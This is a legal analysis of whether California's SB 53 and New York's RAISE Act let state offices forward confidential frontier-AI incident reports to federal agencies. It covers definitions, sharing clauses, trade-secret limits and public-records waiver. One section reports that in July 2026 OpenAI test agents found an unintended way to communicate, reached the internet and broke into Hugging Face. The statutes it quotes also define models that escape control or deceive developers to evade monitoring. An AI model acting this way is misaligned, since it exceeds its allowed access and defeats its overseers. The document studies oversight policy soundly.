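# Whether California and New York may forward confidential frontier AI incident reports to federal agencies

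## The state reporting laws and the question they leave open

California and New York each require the companies building the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents involving those models to a state office. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Both laws keep the reports confidential by exempting them from public records requests. Whether the state offices may forward the reports to federal agencies depends on more than these two statutes.

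California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the trade site Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on March 27, 2026. The changes brought much of the text into line with California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York does not yet receive any reports. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

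### Who must report

Both laws first define the models they cover, then use those definitions to identify the companies they cover. In the enacted California text, LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run has ended. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

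The revenue threshold determines which confidential documents a state office holds. Every frontier developer must file incident reports, whatever its revenue, but only large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. In both states, members of the public may also file incident reports.

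New York's law uses the same thresholds as California's but has a narrower scope. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and that it exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. SB 53 has no such exemption and no express territorial limit. Unlike New York's law, it also protects whistleblowers, and these protections create another kind of confidential document, the covered employee report, which comes from a worker whose job concerns catastrophic risk.

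### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report arises only when there has been a critical safety incident. New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420*, matches California's word for word. Any one of four events qualifies:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
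2. A catastrophic risk, which the statute defines separately, comes to pass and does harm.
3. A frontier model escapes control, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

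Two of these depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and harm to which the model made no material contribution.

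An event in July 2026 showed how high that bar is. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

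The laws' text largely explains why. The limbs on stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone is hurt, and a break-in at a software company does not ordinarily injure anybody. The second limb would have required damage approaching the scale of a catastrophe. The deception limb is the closest fit. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception might not have applied. But that limb would still have required showing that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* records that OpenAI did disclose the events to the European Commission's AI Office.

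Developers have no duty to report an event that falls short of the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and a state office cannot forward a report it never received. A cautious developer might report such an event anyway, but it is uncertain whether the document would count as a report of a critical safety incident, and so whether the permission to share and the public records exemption would cover it.

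Covered employee reports are less constrained. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives California's whistleblower chapter its own definition of a critical safety incident, which adds property damage to the clause on stolen weights and applies to foundation models generally. More importantly, an employee's disclosure can concern a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself, even if no critical safety incident is involved. A whistleblower may therefore tell the state something the company had no obligation to report.

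These boundaries may change. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended that the state expand incident reporting, but this is only a proposal, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a separate annual review, first due by January 1, 2027, in which the department must recommend whether to update definitions such as that of a frontier model.

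### What a report contains and when it is due

An incident report can be short. The California section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* lists the same four. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

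Neither list includes system logs, model outputs or the names of affected organisations. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) criticises the state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. A federal investigator who received a report with only the required information would probably have to ask the company for nearly everything else. New York may consider rules requiring further information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*.

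California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York will give them 72 hours, starting when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A report that arrives on the fifteenth day may be of little use to an agency trying to contain an attack in progress, however quickly the state forwards it.

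Both laws require a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which can be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority could be the FBI, so a federal agency may learn of the most urgent incidents directly from the developer. Forwarding by the state therefore matters more for less urgent incidents and for those whose federal significance the developer did not see or preferred not to raise. In New York, on Wiley Rein's reading, a developer that makes an emergency disclosure must still report the incident to the state within 72 hours.

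Failure to report carries a civil penalty. California caps it at $1 million per violation, while New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* explicitly bars private parties from suing over violations of the New York act.

### The offices that receive the reports

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Developers and members of the public file through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places on the web page of its cybersecurity unit, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC). The portal also accepts summaries of risks from internal use. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers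 and may review those from the public. It must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. From January 1, 2027, it must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state attorney general enforces the law.

How Cal OES will sort the incident reports it receives is still partly undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California faces at the start of implementation. That choice affects forwarding, because an official has to recognise that a report concerns a bank or a power grid before anyone can consider sending it to the responsible agency.

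New York has given the job to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust has opened registration for large frontier developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Its duties to review reports and restrict access to internal-use risk summaries resemble those of Cal OES, and its first annual report is due from January 2028. It can also write regulations to carry out the RAISE Act.

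### Why a state might want to send a report to Washington

The FBI can open a federal criminal investigation and pursue it across state lines and, with the help of foreign police, abroad. CISA can warn operators of critical infrastructure across the country and direct civilian federal agencies to secure their own systems. A sector regulator (a federal agency that supervises one industry, such as banking, energy or medicines) can use its powers over the firms affected by an incident. Neither Cal OES nor the DFS office can do these things, although the DFS office's parent department supervises banks and insurers under New York law.

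No federal statute, however, names an agency to receive reports of this kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the state laws as lessons for a possible federal bill, and the Governor of California's office describes the federal approach so far as voluntary. In early 2026, the closest thing to a federal reporting rule was a December 2025 executive order. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a "reporting and disclosure standard" that would override state laws, though the commission had never regulated AI developers in that way (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie considered Congress the more likely route to displacing the RAISE Act. If Congress did displace the state reporting duties, the state offices could have few new reports to forward.

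Both state laws provide for a federal reporting channel. Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer may then comply by meeting the federal standard. New York also requires the developer to send the DFS office a copy of any such report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. California has no matching requirement, so if its office designates a federal standard, federal authorities could receive a report that the state does not have.

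### What "may lawfully forward" means

A state agency has the powers its legislature gives it, so the first question is whether state law authorises Cal OES or the DFS office to send a given document to a given federal agency. Even if it does, a duty of confidentiality under another law, such as trade secret or privacy law, may forbid the transfer or attach conditions to it. A public records exemption allows an agency to refuse requests from the public, but it does not by itself impose such a duty or determine what the agency may share with other parts of government.

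The remaining question is whether the receiving federal agency has the power to accept the material and the means to protect it. Once a federal agency holds a report, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs public requests for it, and a state legislature cannot add exemptions to a federal statute. Even if the DFS office had clear authority to send CISA a detailed technical report, the protection of CISA's copy against disclosure would rest on different rules from those under which the developer had filed.

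Both statutes contain a sharing clause that expressly permits the state office to send incident reports to "the federal government" in California's case and to "other governmental entities" in New York's. The dispute is over which confidential documents the clauses cover and how far they displace the other rules that protect those documents.

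## What the California and New York statutes permit

California's sharing clause names the federal government as a recipient, while New York's does not but is probably worded broadly enough to include federal agencies. The clauses also cover different documents, with California's extending to covered employee reports and New York's to internal-use risk summaries. Neither clause requires the state office to ask the developer before sharing a document, or to obtain any promise from the agency that receives it.

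### The two sharing clauses

California's sharing clause is subdivision (e) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. New York's is subdivision 5 of section 1422 of the General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Reporting* (2026). Both use the word "may", so they permit sharing but don't require it.

| | California, section 22757.13(e) | New York, section 1422(5) |
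|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Cal OES or the Attorney General | The DFS office |
| Recipients | The Legislature, the Governor, "the federal government" or "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities"; the office must consider sending to the state attorney general |
| Incident reports | Covered | Covered |
| Covered employee reports | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Not mentioned | Covered |
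| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security | Sender "shall strongly consider" them | Office "may consider" them |
| Other factors | None | Severity, continuing risk, legal obligations, need for coordination, availability of information |
| Public records exemption specifically for forwarded reports | None | Exempt under New York's public records law |
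| Developer's consent, notice to the developer, promise from the recipient | Not required | Not required |

In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General would normally hold different documents. Developers file incident reports with Cal OES, while the whistleblower chapter protects employees who take information to the Attorney General. Cal OES need not pass incident reports to the Attorney General, but it may, because the Attorney General enforces SB 53 and so is plainly an "appropriate" state agency. If it does, either office could send the same report to a federal agency. In New York, the clause authorizes only the DFS office to forward reports. If that office sends a report to the state attorney general, the attorney general will need some other authority to send it to a federal agency.

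In California's list of recipients, the word "appropriate" qualifies only "state agencies". Cal OES may therefore send a report to any part of the federal government without showing that the agency has jurisdiction over the incident. Neither clause restricts what a recipient does with a report, so a federal agency could pass it to another if federal law allowed.

California's main safeguard is the duty to "strongly consider" the four listed risks. An official who ignored them would break the law, but the statute does not set a level of risk at which Cal OES must withhold a report. Cal OES could find that a report contains valuable trade secrets and still send it because the danger to the public mattered more. Two of the risks, those to public safety and national security, may favour sending a report as often as withholding it. The statute does not require a written record of this reasoning,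 although an official who expected a legal challenge would be wise to keep one.

New York's office has more discretion than California's. It "may consider" the same four risks, and the statute lists other factors only as examples. A developer that objected to a transfer would find little support in the text.

Neither state has to warn a developer before forwarding the developer's report, let it mark passages for redaction, or tell it afterwards, so the developer might first learn of the transfer from a federal investigator. Neither clause requires a sharing agreement. But a power to send a document ordinarily includes a power to send it on conditions, so both states can insist on an agreement before they release anything.

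### How legislators wrote the clauses

California's clause began as a committee amendment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, prints the proposed text. Under that text, developers would have reported to the Attorney General, who alone could have forwarded the reports. It already named the federal government as a recipient.

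The committee reasoned that if only the Attorney General saw the reports, officials able to respond to a danger might overlook it. But its explanation listed only the Governor, state departments and the Legislature as recipients. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written in September, repeated that list. Neither document explains why the clause included the federal government. That omission should not matter much to a court, because a committee's incomplete summary cannot remove a recipient that the enacted text names.

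The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the September 2 version of the bill, under which developers reported to the Attorney General. Amendments on September 5 had them report to Cal OES instead, and the Assembly passed the bill a week later, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Attorney General kept the power to forward reports.

The change sent the reports to an agency that already had some responsibility for exchanging information. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted that existing law made Cal-CSIC the central hub of the state government's cybersecurity work and had it coordinate information sharing. The same analysis still included cost estimates for the Department of Justice, which expected to need eight staff to review reports and enforce the law, but none for Cal OES, which would now do much of the reviewing and decide what to forward.

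Legislators also changed the conditions on sharing by removing the July text's requirement that transfers be "in accordance with relevant law" and adding the duty to consider risks. The omission is weak evidence that Cal OES is free from other confidentiality rules, though a state lawyer could argue this, because agencies must follow other laws whether or not a particular statute mentions them. The closing provisions of the enacted SB 53 also preserve existing duties, rights and remedies, so a developer could still invoke trade secret law. The terms of that law would determine its effect on a transfer.

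New York also changed which office receives reports. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 directed developers to disclose safety incidents to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. An amending bill replaced them with a new office, which is now within DFS. That bill was introduced on January 8, 2026 and became law on March 27, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026).

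That change made forwarding more important. The attorney general, once a direct recipient, will now see reports only if the DFS office sends them, which the office must consider doing. The homeland security division has also lost its direct access, and because the sharing clause does not mention it, it can receive reports only as one of the "other governmental entities".

### Whether "governmental entities" includes federal agencies

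This history gives some support to a narrow reading of New York's clause, in which the phrase refers to the state and local bodies that no longer receive reports directly. The wording of the public records exemption also supports this reading. Any report that the DFS office sends to "another governmental entity" is exempt from disclosure under New York's Freedom of Information Law (article six of the Public Officers Law), which governs state and local bodies but not federal agencies. If the FBI is a governmental entity, the exemption appears to cover reports that New York cannot protect from disclosure. A court might prefer a reading under which every recipient could honour the exemption.

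A developer could add that New York's drafters mentioned federal bodies expressly when they meant them. Another part of the same section requires developers to provide the office with copies of certain reports they file with "federal authorities". California's clause, which names the federal government, was already law when New York amended its act.

The broader reading is still more convincing. In ordinary English the FBI is a governmental entity, and the clause does not limit the term to New York entities. The contrast with California also proves less than it seems, because New York left out every recipient on California's list, including the Governor and the Legislature. Few people would conclude that the DFS office may not send a report to New York's governor. The drafters seem to have replaced the list with a general phrase.

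The surrounding provisions fit that explanation. The office may consider risks to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility, and the need to coordinate with "other governmental agencies or other entities". The public records exemption still has a purpose when the recipient is a state or local agency. The rule on copies needed a narrower term because it concerns only reports that developers file with the federal government.

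No court has interpreted the phrase because the section is not yet in force. A DFS office regulation defining the phrase to include federal agencies would make a challenge harder. A court could still find that the definition exceeded the statute, but the ordinary meaning of the words would favour the office.

### Incident reports

Both clauses cover ordinary incident reports and amended reports that developers file after learning more. They also cover reports from the public, because each statute sets up a single system through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Neither clause requires an office to review a report before forwarding it, so an office could send the FBI an unverified tip from the public.

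Incidents involving a model that the developer was using internally are more complicated, because Cal OES's need-to-know rule applies to "any reports related to internal use". Legislators probably had internal-use risk summaries in mind, since the rule directly follows the provision on them. But its wording is broad enough to cover an incident report that the developer has marked as connected with internal use.

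Even if the rule applies, Cal OES may forward the incident report because the sharing clause expressly covers it, but the office would need to be more selective about who receives it. Sending it to a named investigator would be easier to defend than sending it to a shared mailbox at a large federal department.

### Covered employee reports

California's clause expressly covers these reports, and the Attorney General is the official most likely to forward them. But a report qualifies only if it comes from a "covered employee", meaning someone employed to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments excluded contractors, such as outside testers and auditors, according to the September committee analysis. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* likewise finds that companies providing evaluations have no protection against retaliation. The clause's provision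 for employee reports would therefore not cover an outside tester's letter to the Attorney General. But if the tester reported a critical safety incident through the public portal, Cal OES could forward the submission as an incident report.

The clause does not protect the employee's identity, because the four risks that the sender must consider do not include exposing a whistleblower. Elsewhere, SB 53 requires the Attorney General's annual summary of employee reports to omit anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, but no equivalent rule applies when the Attorney General sends the original report to a federal agency.

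Another California law fills part of this gap. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. As the September analysis explains, the Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority, and whoever conducts the initial review must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential. An employee who writes to the Attorney General outside the hotline might not have the same protection.

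SB 53 also bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who takes qualifying information to "a federal authority". An employee who wants the FBI to know about a danger can therefore tell the FBI directly, without depending on the Attorney General's decision.

New York's clause has no category for employee reports, but if an employee reports a critical safety incident to the DFS office, the office could treat the report as one from a member of the public and forward it. A complaint about a developer's general safety practices would not qualify, because it would not report an incident.

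### Internal-use risk summaries

New York expressly lets its office forward internal-use risk summaries. California's sharing clause lists only incident reports and covered employee reports. The omission of internal-use assessments seems deliberate, because the next subdivision lists them with those two kinds of reports when it exempts all three from public records requests.

In July 2025, the bill's sharing clause and public records exemption covered the same three kinds of document: incident reports, employee reports and summaries of independent audits. Legislators later dropped the audit requirement and removed the audit summaries from both lists. They then added internal-use assessments to the exemption but not to the sharing clause. A court will usually assume that a legislature acted deliberately when it revises two neighbouring lists and adds an item to only one.

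The drafters may have left internal-use assessments out of the sharing clause by mistake. Under the July draft, developers would have published these assessments, so the state would not have needed permission to share them. The late amendments made them confidential. At the September 11 hearing, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the committee that companies would send them "confidentially" to Cal OES instead of reporting them publicly, according to a transcript from the news organisation CalMatters. But the drafters also revised the sharing clause to add Cal OES as a sender, which makes an oversight less likely.

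The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also pressed for tighter security. They warned that Cal OES would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirement could make people less safe. In the passages the committee printed, they did not specifically object to federal access, but their concern helps explain why legislators might have wanted as few people as possible to have the summaries.

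Cal OES would have some arguments for forwarding a summary anyway. The need-to-know rule limits access to certain "personnel" but does not require them to be the office's own staff. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes, which include helping public authorities respond to emerging risks. The legislature also justified secrecy by citing the harm that public disclosure could cause, and a confidential transfer to a federal agency is not public disclosure.

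These arguments show that a transfer might be compatible with SB 53's aims, but the statute's text does not expressly authorize Cal OES to forward an internal-use risk summary to a federal agency. Cal OES would need authority under another law, such as the one that governs Cal-CSIC.

The gap is smaller in practice than in law because a developer can give its own summary to a federal agency or agree to let Cal OES do so, in which case the party most likely to object would have consented. If a summary revealed a critical safety incident, the developer would have to file an incident report about it, and Cal OES could forward that report. Under the clause, Cal OES probably cannot regularly send a federal agency summaries that describe risks before anything has gone wrong.

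New York limits its permission by requiring the DFS office to take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict reports about internal use to personnel authorised to know the information. The office would hardly meet this requirement if it sent a summary to a federal agency without asking who would read it. This requirement is the closest either statute comes to requiring a sharing agreement, although a simple written assurance might be enough.

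Illinois has been the most restrictive of the three states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's clause closely. It lets the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency send incident reports to the federal government and requires them to "strongly consider" the same risks.

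But the Illinois clause covers only incident reports. The act exempts covered employee reports, internal-use assessments and unredacted audit reports from public records requests, but its permission to share does not extend to them. Illinois legislators could have used the California and New York laws as models, but they adopted neither state's additional category. Their choice shows that a legislature can make a document confidential without authorising officials to send it to the federal government, though it cannot establish what California's legislature meant a year earlier.

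### Voluntary reports of lesser events

A developer may want to tell the state about an event that does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. Both clauses cover "reports of critical safety incidents", but it is unclear whether the event must meet the definition or whether the developer only has to report it as a critical safety incident.

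There are strong practical reasons to accept the developer's description. The reporting form calls for the reasons the incident qualifies, and New York's 72-hour deadline can start when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Both rules allow for developers sometimes reporting before all the facts are known. If an office could forward a report only when the event actually met the definition, it might have to complete an investigation before it could warn anyone. A report that a developer files in good faith as a critical safety incident should therefore fall within the clause, even if the developer turns out to have been wrong.

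A letter that describes an event as falling below the threshold does not report a critical safety incident. Neither clause would expressly permit the state to forward it, and the developer could not count on the public records exemption. General state law would govern both forwarding and public disclosure. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to file a borderline event as a possible critical safety incident and explain the uncertainty.

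California also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. But under the statute's definitions, every type of critical safety incident involves a frontier model, so the provision, read literally, covers no incidents. A court would probably avoid that result by treating these filings as critical safety incident reports under the sharing and confidentiality rules. New York's reporting section has no equivalent provision.

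The clauses would have covered more events under the early California draft. In July 2025 its definition of an incident included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. The committee's amendments would also have required a report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. By September legislators had removed or narrowed all these provisions, partly to address opponents' concerns. The break-in at Hugging Face might well have qualified under the earlier wording if it damaged the company's property.

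### Oral briefings and written analyses

Federal officials may find a telephone call or a technical assessment more useful than the short form a developer files. Neither statute defines "transmit" or "report", and a developer could argue that the clauses permit an office to send only the document. SB 53 uses the wider word "information" elsewhere, including in the provisions on employee disclosures and annual summaries.

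That argument is weak when a briefing only repeats the report. If Cal OES may give the FBI the full document, it would be strange to forbid an official from reading it aloud or sending part of it. A partial disclosure also exposes less of the developer's information, which is the aim of the duty to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity.

The clause may not cover material that officials add from other sources. Suppose Cal OES questions the developer after an incident, compares the answers with the developer's internal-use risk summaries and writes an assessment for CISA. The clause would support sharing the parts of the assessment that came from the incident report. It would not obviously cover the developer's later answers, unless the company filed them as an amended report. It would not cover the contents of the summaries, because the limits on a document still apply when Cal OES describes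 it in another document or discusses it by telephone.

A state office's analysis of an incident report may also have less protection from public records requests than the report itself. California exempts incident reports "submitted to" Cal OES, and a memo by the office's own staff does not fit that description. New York's exemption for forwarded material is broader, applying to "any report transmitted from the office", which could include one that the office wrote itself. In either state, it is safer to send the original report with a short covering note and keep any further analysis separate.

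### The 24-hour disclosure

The most urgent information can reach a federal agency without passing through either state office, because developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury. The developer chooses that authority based on the nature of the incident. The FBI would be a natural choice for a cyberattack or a weapons threat that crosses state lines.

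California's legislators added this duty because they doubted the Attorney General could respond quickly enough to an emergency. According to the July analysis, law enforcement would be better placed to act if, for example, a developer learned that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. The duty stayed in the bill after Cal OES replaced the Attorney General.

The enacted definition of a critical safety incident may exclude the committee's own example. The 24-hour duty applies only once such an incident has occurred, and three of the four types require that somebody has been harmed, so a weapon that its maker has not yet used would not qualify under those three. Unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes, the developer might have no legal duty to report the danger, even though it was imminent. The developer could still call the FBI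 voluntarily, and a responsible company almost certainly would.

An emergency disclosure does not appear to replace the report to the state, although California's 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could suggest that a developer needs to comply with only one. According to the September committee analysis, developers would alert law enforcement and then still have 15 days to report to Cal OES. In a CalMatters transcript of a hearing on an earlier version of the bill, Wiener also described two separate steps.

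The federal agency may therefore hear about an incident two weeks before Cal OES does. A report forwarded by the state could still be useful, particularly if it corrects what the developer said in the first hours or if the developer called an agency that could not help. But the sharing clause does not apply to the developer's original disclosure. Cal OES does not consider the developer's trade secrets before the FBI receives that disclosure, and the public records exemption for reports submitted to Cal OES does not cover the FBI's notes of the call.

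### Federal standards that can replace state reporting

Developers may one day report to the federal government instead of the state, under a federal standard that the state office has designated by regulation. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to follow that standard, the state treats it as complying with state reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.

The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules, or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to the state. If the standard stops meeting these conditions, the office must withdraw the designation. The September committee analysis suggested that California's provision might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard.

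Because a guidance document can qualify, a state could give legal force to an otherwise voluntary federal standard. A developer that chose to follow the guidance and then failed to do so would violate state law. In California, a large developer could face a civil penalty for this even if no federal agency had the power to punish it.

These provisions would reduce the need for forwarding but not eliminate it. A developer that followed a designated standard would send its incident reports to the federal body specified in the standard. New York would receive a copy at the same time, and the DFS office could forward that copy to a different federal agency under its sharing clause. For example, if a developer reported a banking incident to CISA, the office could send its copy to a federal banking regulator.

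California has no such rule, so Cal OES might have to ask the federal government for a report that it would ordinarily have received first. It would still receive summaries of internal-use risks, because the federal standard would replace only the incident reporting section of the law, and the duty to submit summaries is in a different section. New York's substitution is similarly limited. Both states could then have regular summaries of internal-use risks while the federal government had the incident reports, and only New York would have express permission to forward the summaries.

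Illinois makes designation mandatory, while California and New York leave it to the office's discretion. The Illinois conditions are harder to meet, however, because a federal standard must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois act. A developer that follows the standard then counts as complying with the entire act, not just its rules on incident reports.

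A federal contract could also keep a report from reaching California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a defence contract prohibited a developer from disclosing an incident outside the federal government, the developer might not have to report it to Cal OES. The contracting agency could then know about the incident while the FBI, CISA and the relevant sector regulator did not, and California would have no report to forward to them.

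## State rules on confidentiality, trade secrets and personal data

The sharing clauses allow state officials to forward documents, but another state law could still forbid a particular transfer or cause the state to lose its right to withhold its own copy. Neither is likely for an ordinary incident report. Problems are more likely with California's internal-use risk summaries and with documents that identify people, especially whistleblowers.

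### Exemptions and duties of secrecy

The main exemptions in California's Public Records Act let an agency withhold a document but don't require it to. The California Court of Appeal called them "permissive, not mandatory" in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu USD* (2012), in which a teacher tried to stop a school district from releasing records of a misconduct complaint. An agency loses this choice when another law requires it to keep the document confidential. The court gave police officers' personnel files and pupils' school records as examples.

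Both states' AI laws only exempt ordinary incident reports from public records disclosure, so an official cannot violate the exemption by forwarding a report to the FBI. Some other documents are also subject to a duty of confidentiality.

| Document | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Exemption | Exemption |
| Incident report involving internal use | Exemption, and probably a duty to limit access | Exemption, and probably a duty to limit access |
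| Internal-use risk summary | Exemption and a duty to limit access | Duty to limit access, and an exemption with a drafting flaw |
| Covered employee report | Exemption, and a temporary duty of confidence if it came through the Attorney General's hotline | No such category |

New York's exemption for assessments of internal use has a faulty cross-reference. It covers assessments filed under section 1421 of the General Business Law, but in the text the New York State Senate publishes, the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. A separate exemption for forwarded material covers "any report", although the same subdivision distinguishes reports from summaries. Someone requesting a summary could therefore argue that neither exemption covers it. A court would probably disagree, because section 1422 elsewhere seems to treat the summaries as "reports related to internal use", and the legislature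 clearly meant to keep them private. The DFS office would still be wise to claim the trade secret exemption too.

The difference between an exemption and a duty also determines what a developer could achieve in court. *Marken* allows a person who would be harmed by an agency's planned release of information to seek a writ of mandate, an order requiring the agency to obey the law, if the law prohibits that release. The case concerned release to the public, but the writ is a general remedy and should also be available against an unlawful transfer between agencies.

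A court will not use the writ to control an official's discretion. If Cal OES ignored the four risks that SB 53 requires it to consider, a developer could obtain an order requiring it to consider them, but not one requiring it to withhold the incident report. The developer would have a better case against sharing an internal-use risk summary, because Cal OES must limit access to those summaries and has no express permission to share them. But neither state has to warn developers before a transfer, so a developer might not learn of one in time to sue.

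### Waiver in California

Under California Government Code § 7921.505, an agency that discloses an exempt record to "a member of the public" waives the exemption, and anyone else can then demand the record. The section does not list SB 53's exemption by number, but its list ends with "other similar provisions of law", which probably includes it. If Cal OES waived the exemption by sending a report to the FBI, a journalist could obtain Cal OES's copy.

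The rule came from a dispute about private recipients. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Ardon v. City of LA* (2016), a state agency that licensed debt collectors routinely gave collectors consumers' complaints about them, but refused to give the complaints to the Black Panther Party. In 1974 the Court of Appeal ordered the agency to release them, reasoning that officials could not choose who received an exempt record. The legislature added that principle to the Public Records Act in 1981.

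Section 7920.515 of the *California Code, Government Code* excludes from "member of the public" anyone who works for or represents a federal, state or local agency and is acting in that capacity. The waiver rule therefore does not apply when Cal OES sends a report to an FBI agent or a CISA analyst acting in an official role.

A requester could object to this reading and argue that a transfer without a promise of confidentiality is a waiver. The waiver section has an exception for disclosure to a governmental agency "that agrees to treat the disclosed material as confidential". If government officials never count as members of the public, this exception seems to have no purpose, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. In *Ardon*, the court also gave the exception as an example of how an agency may disclose a record selectively without waiving an exemption.

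The definition should prevail because it expressly covers federal agencies. The exception would still have some use, since the definition does not mention foreign or tribal governments. *Ardon* concerned a city that had accidentally given privileged documents to an opposing lawyer, so the court did not have to decide whether a transfer between agencies requires a promise.

A promise of confidentiality is still worth obtaining. It takes little effort, and without one, anyone could ask for Cal OES's copy if a court rejected the argument from the definition. The exception does not require the promise to be in writing, but a written one is easier to prove. The exception also limits access to people whom the head of the receiving agency has authorised in writing, and it restricts that agency to uses consistent with existing law. To be sure of meeting these conditions, Cal OES would want a short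 document in which the federal agency agreed to confidentiality and confirmed who could read the report. In an emergency, Cal OES could reasonably rely on the definition and send the report without waiting for the document.

Sending the report to the wrong recipients is a bigger risk. If Cal OES emailed an incident report to the FBI and copied in a company that had suffered a cyberattack, it would probably waive the exemption, because the company's staff are members of the public. If the FBI instead showed the company the report later, on its own initiative, the waiver rule would not apply, because it covers only disclosures by state and local agencies.

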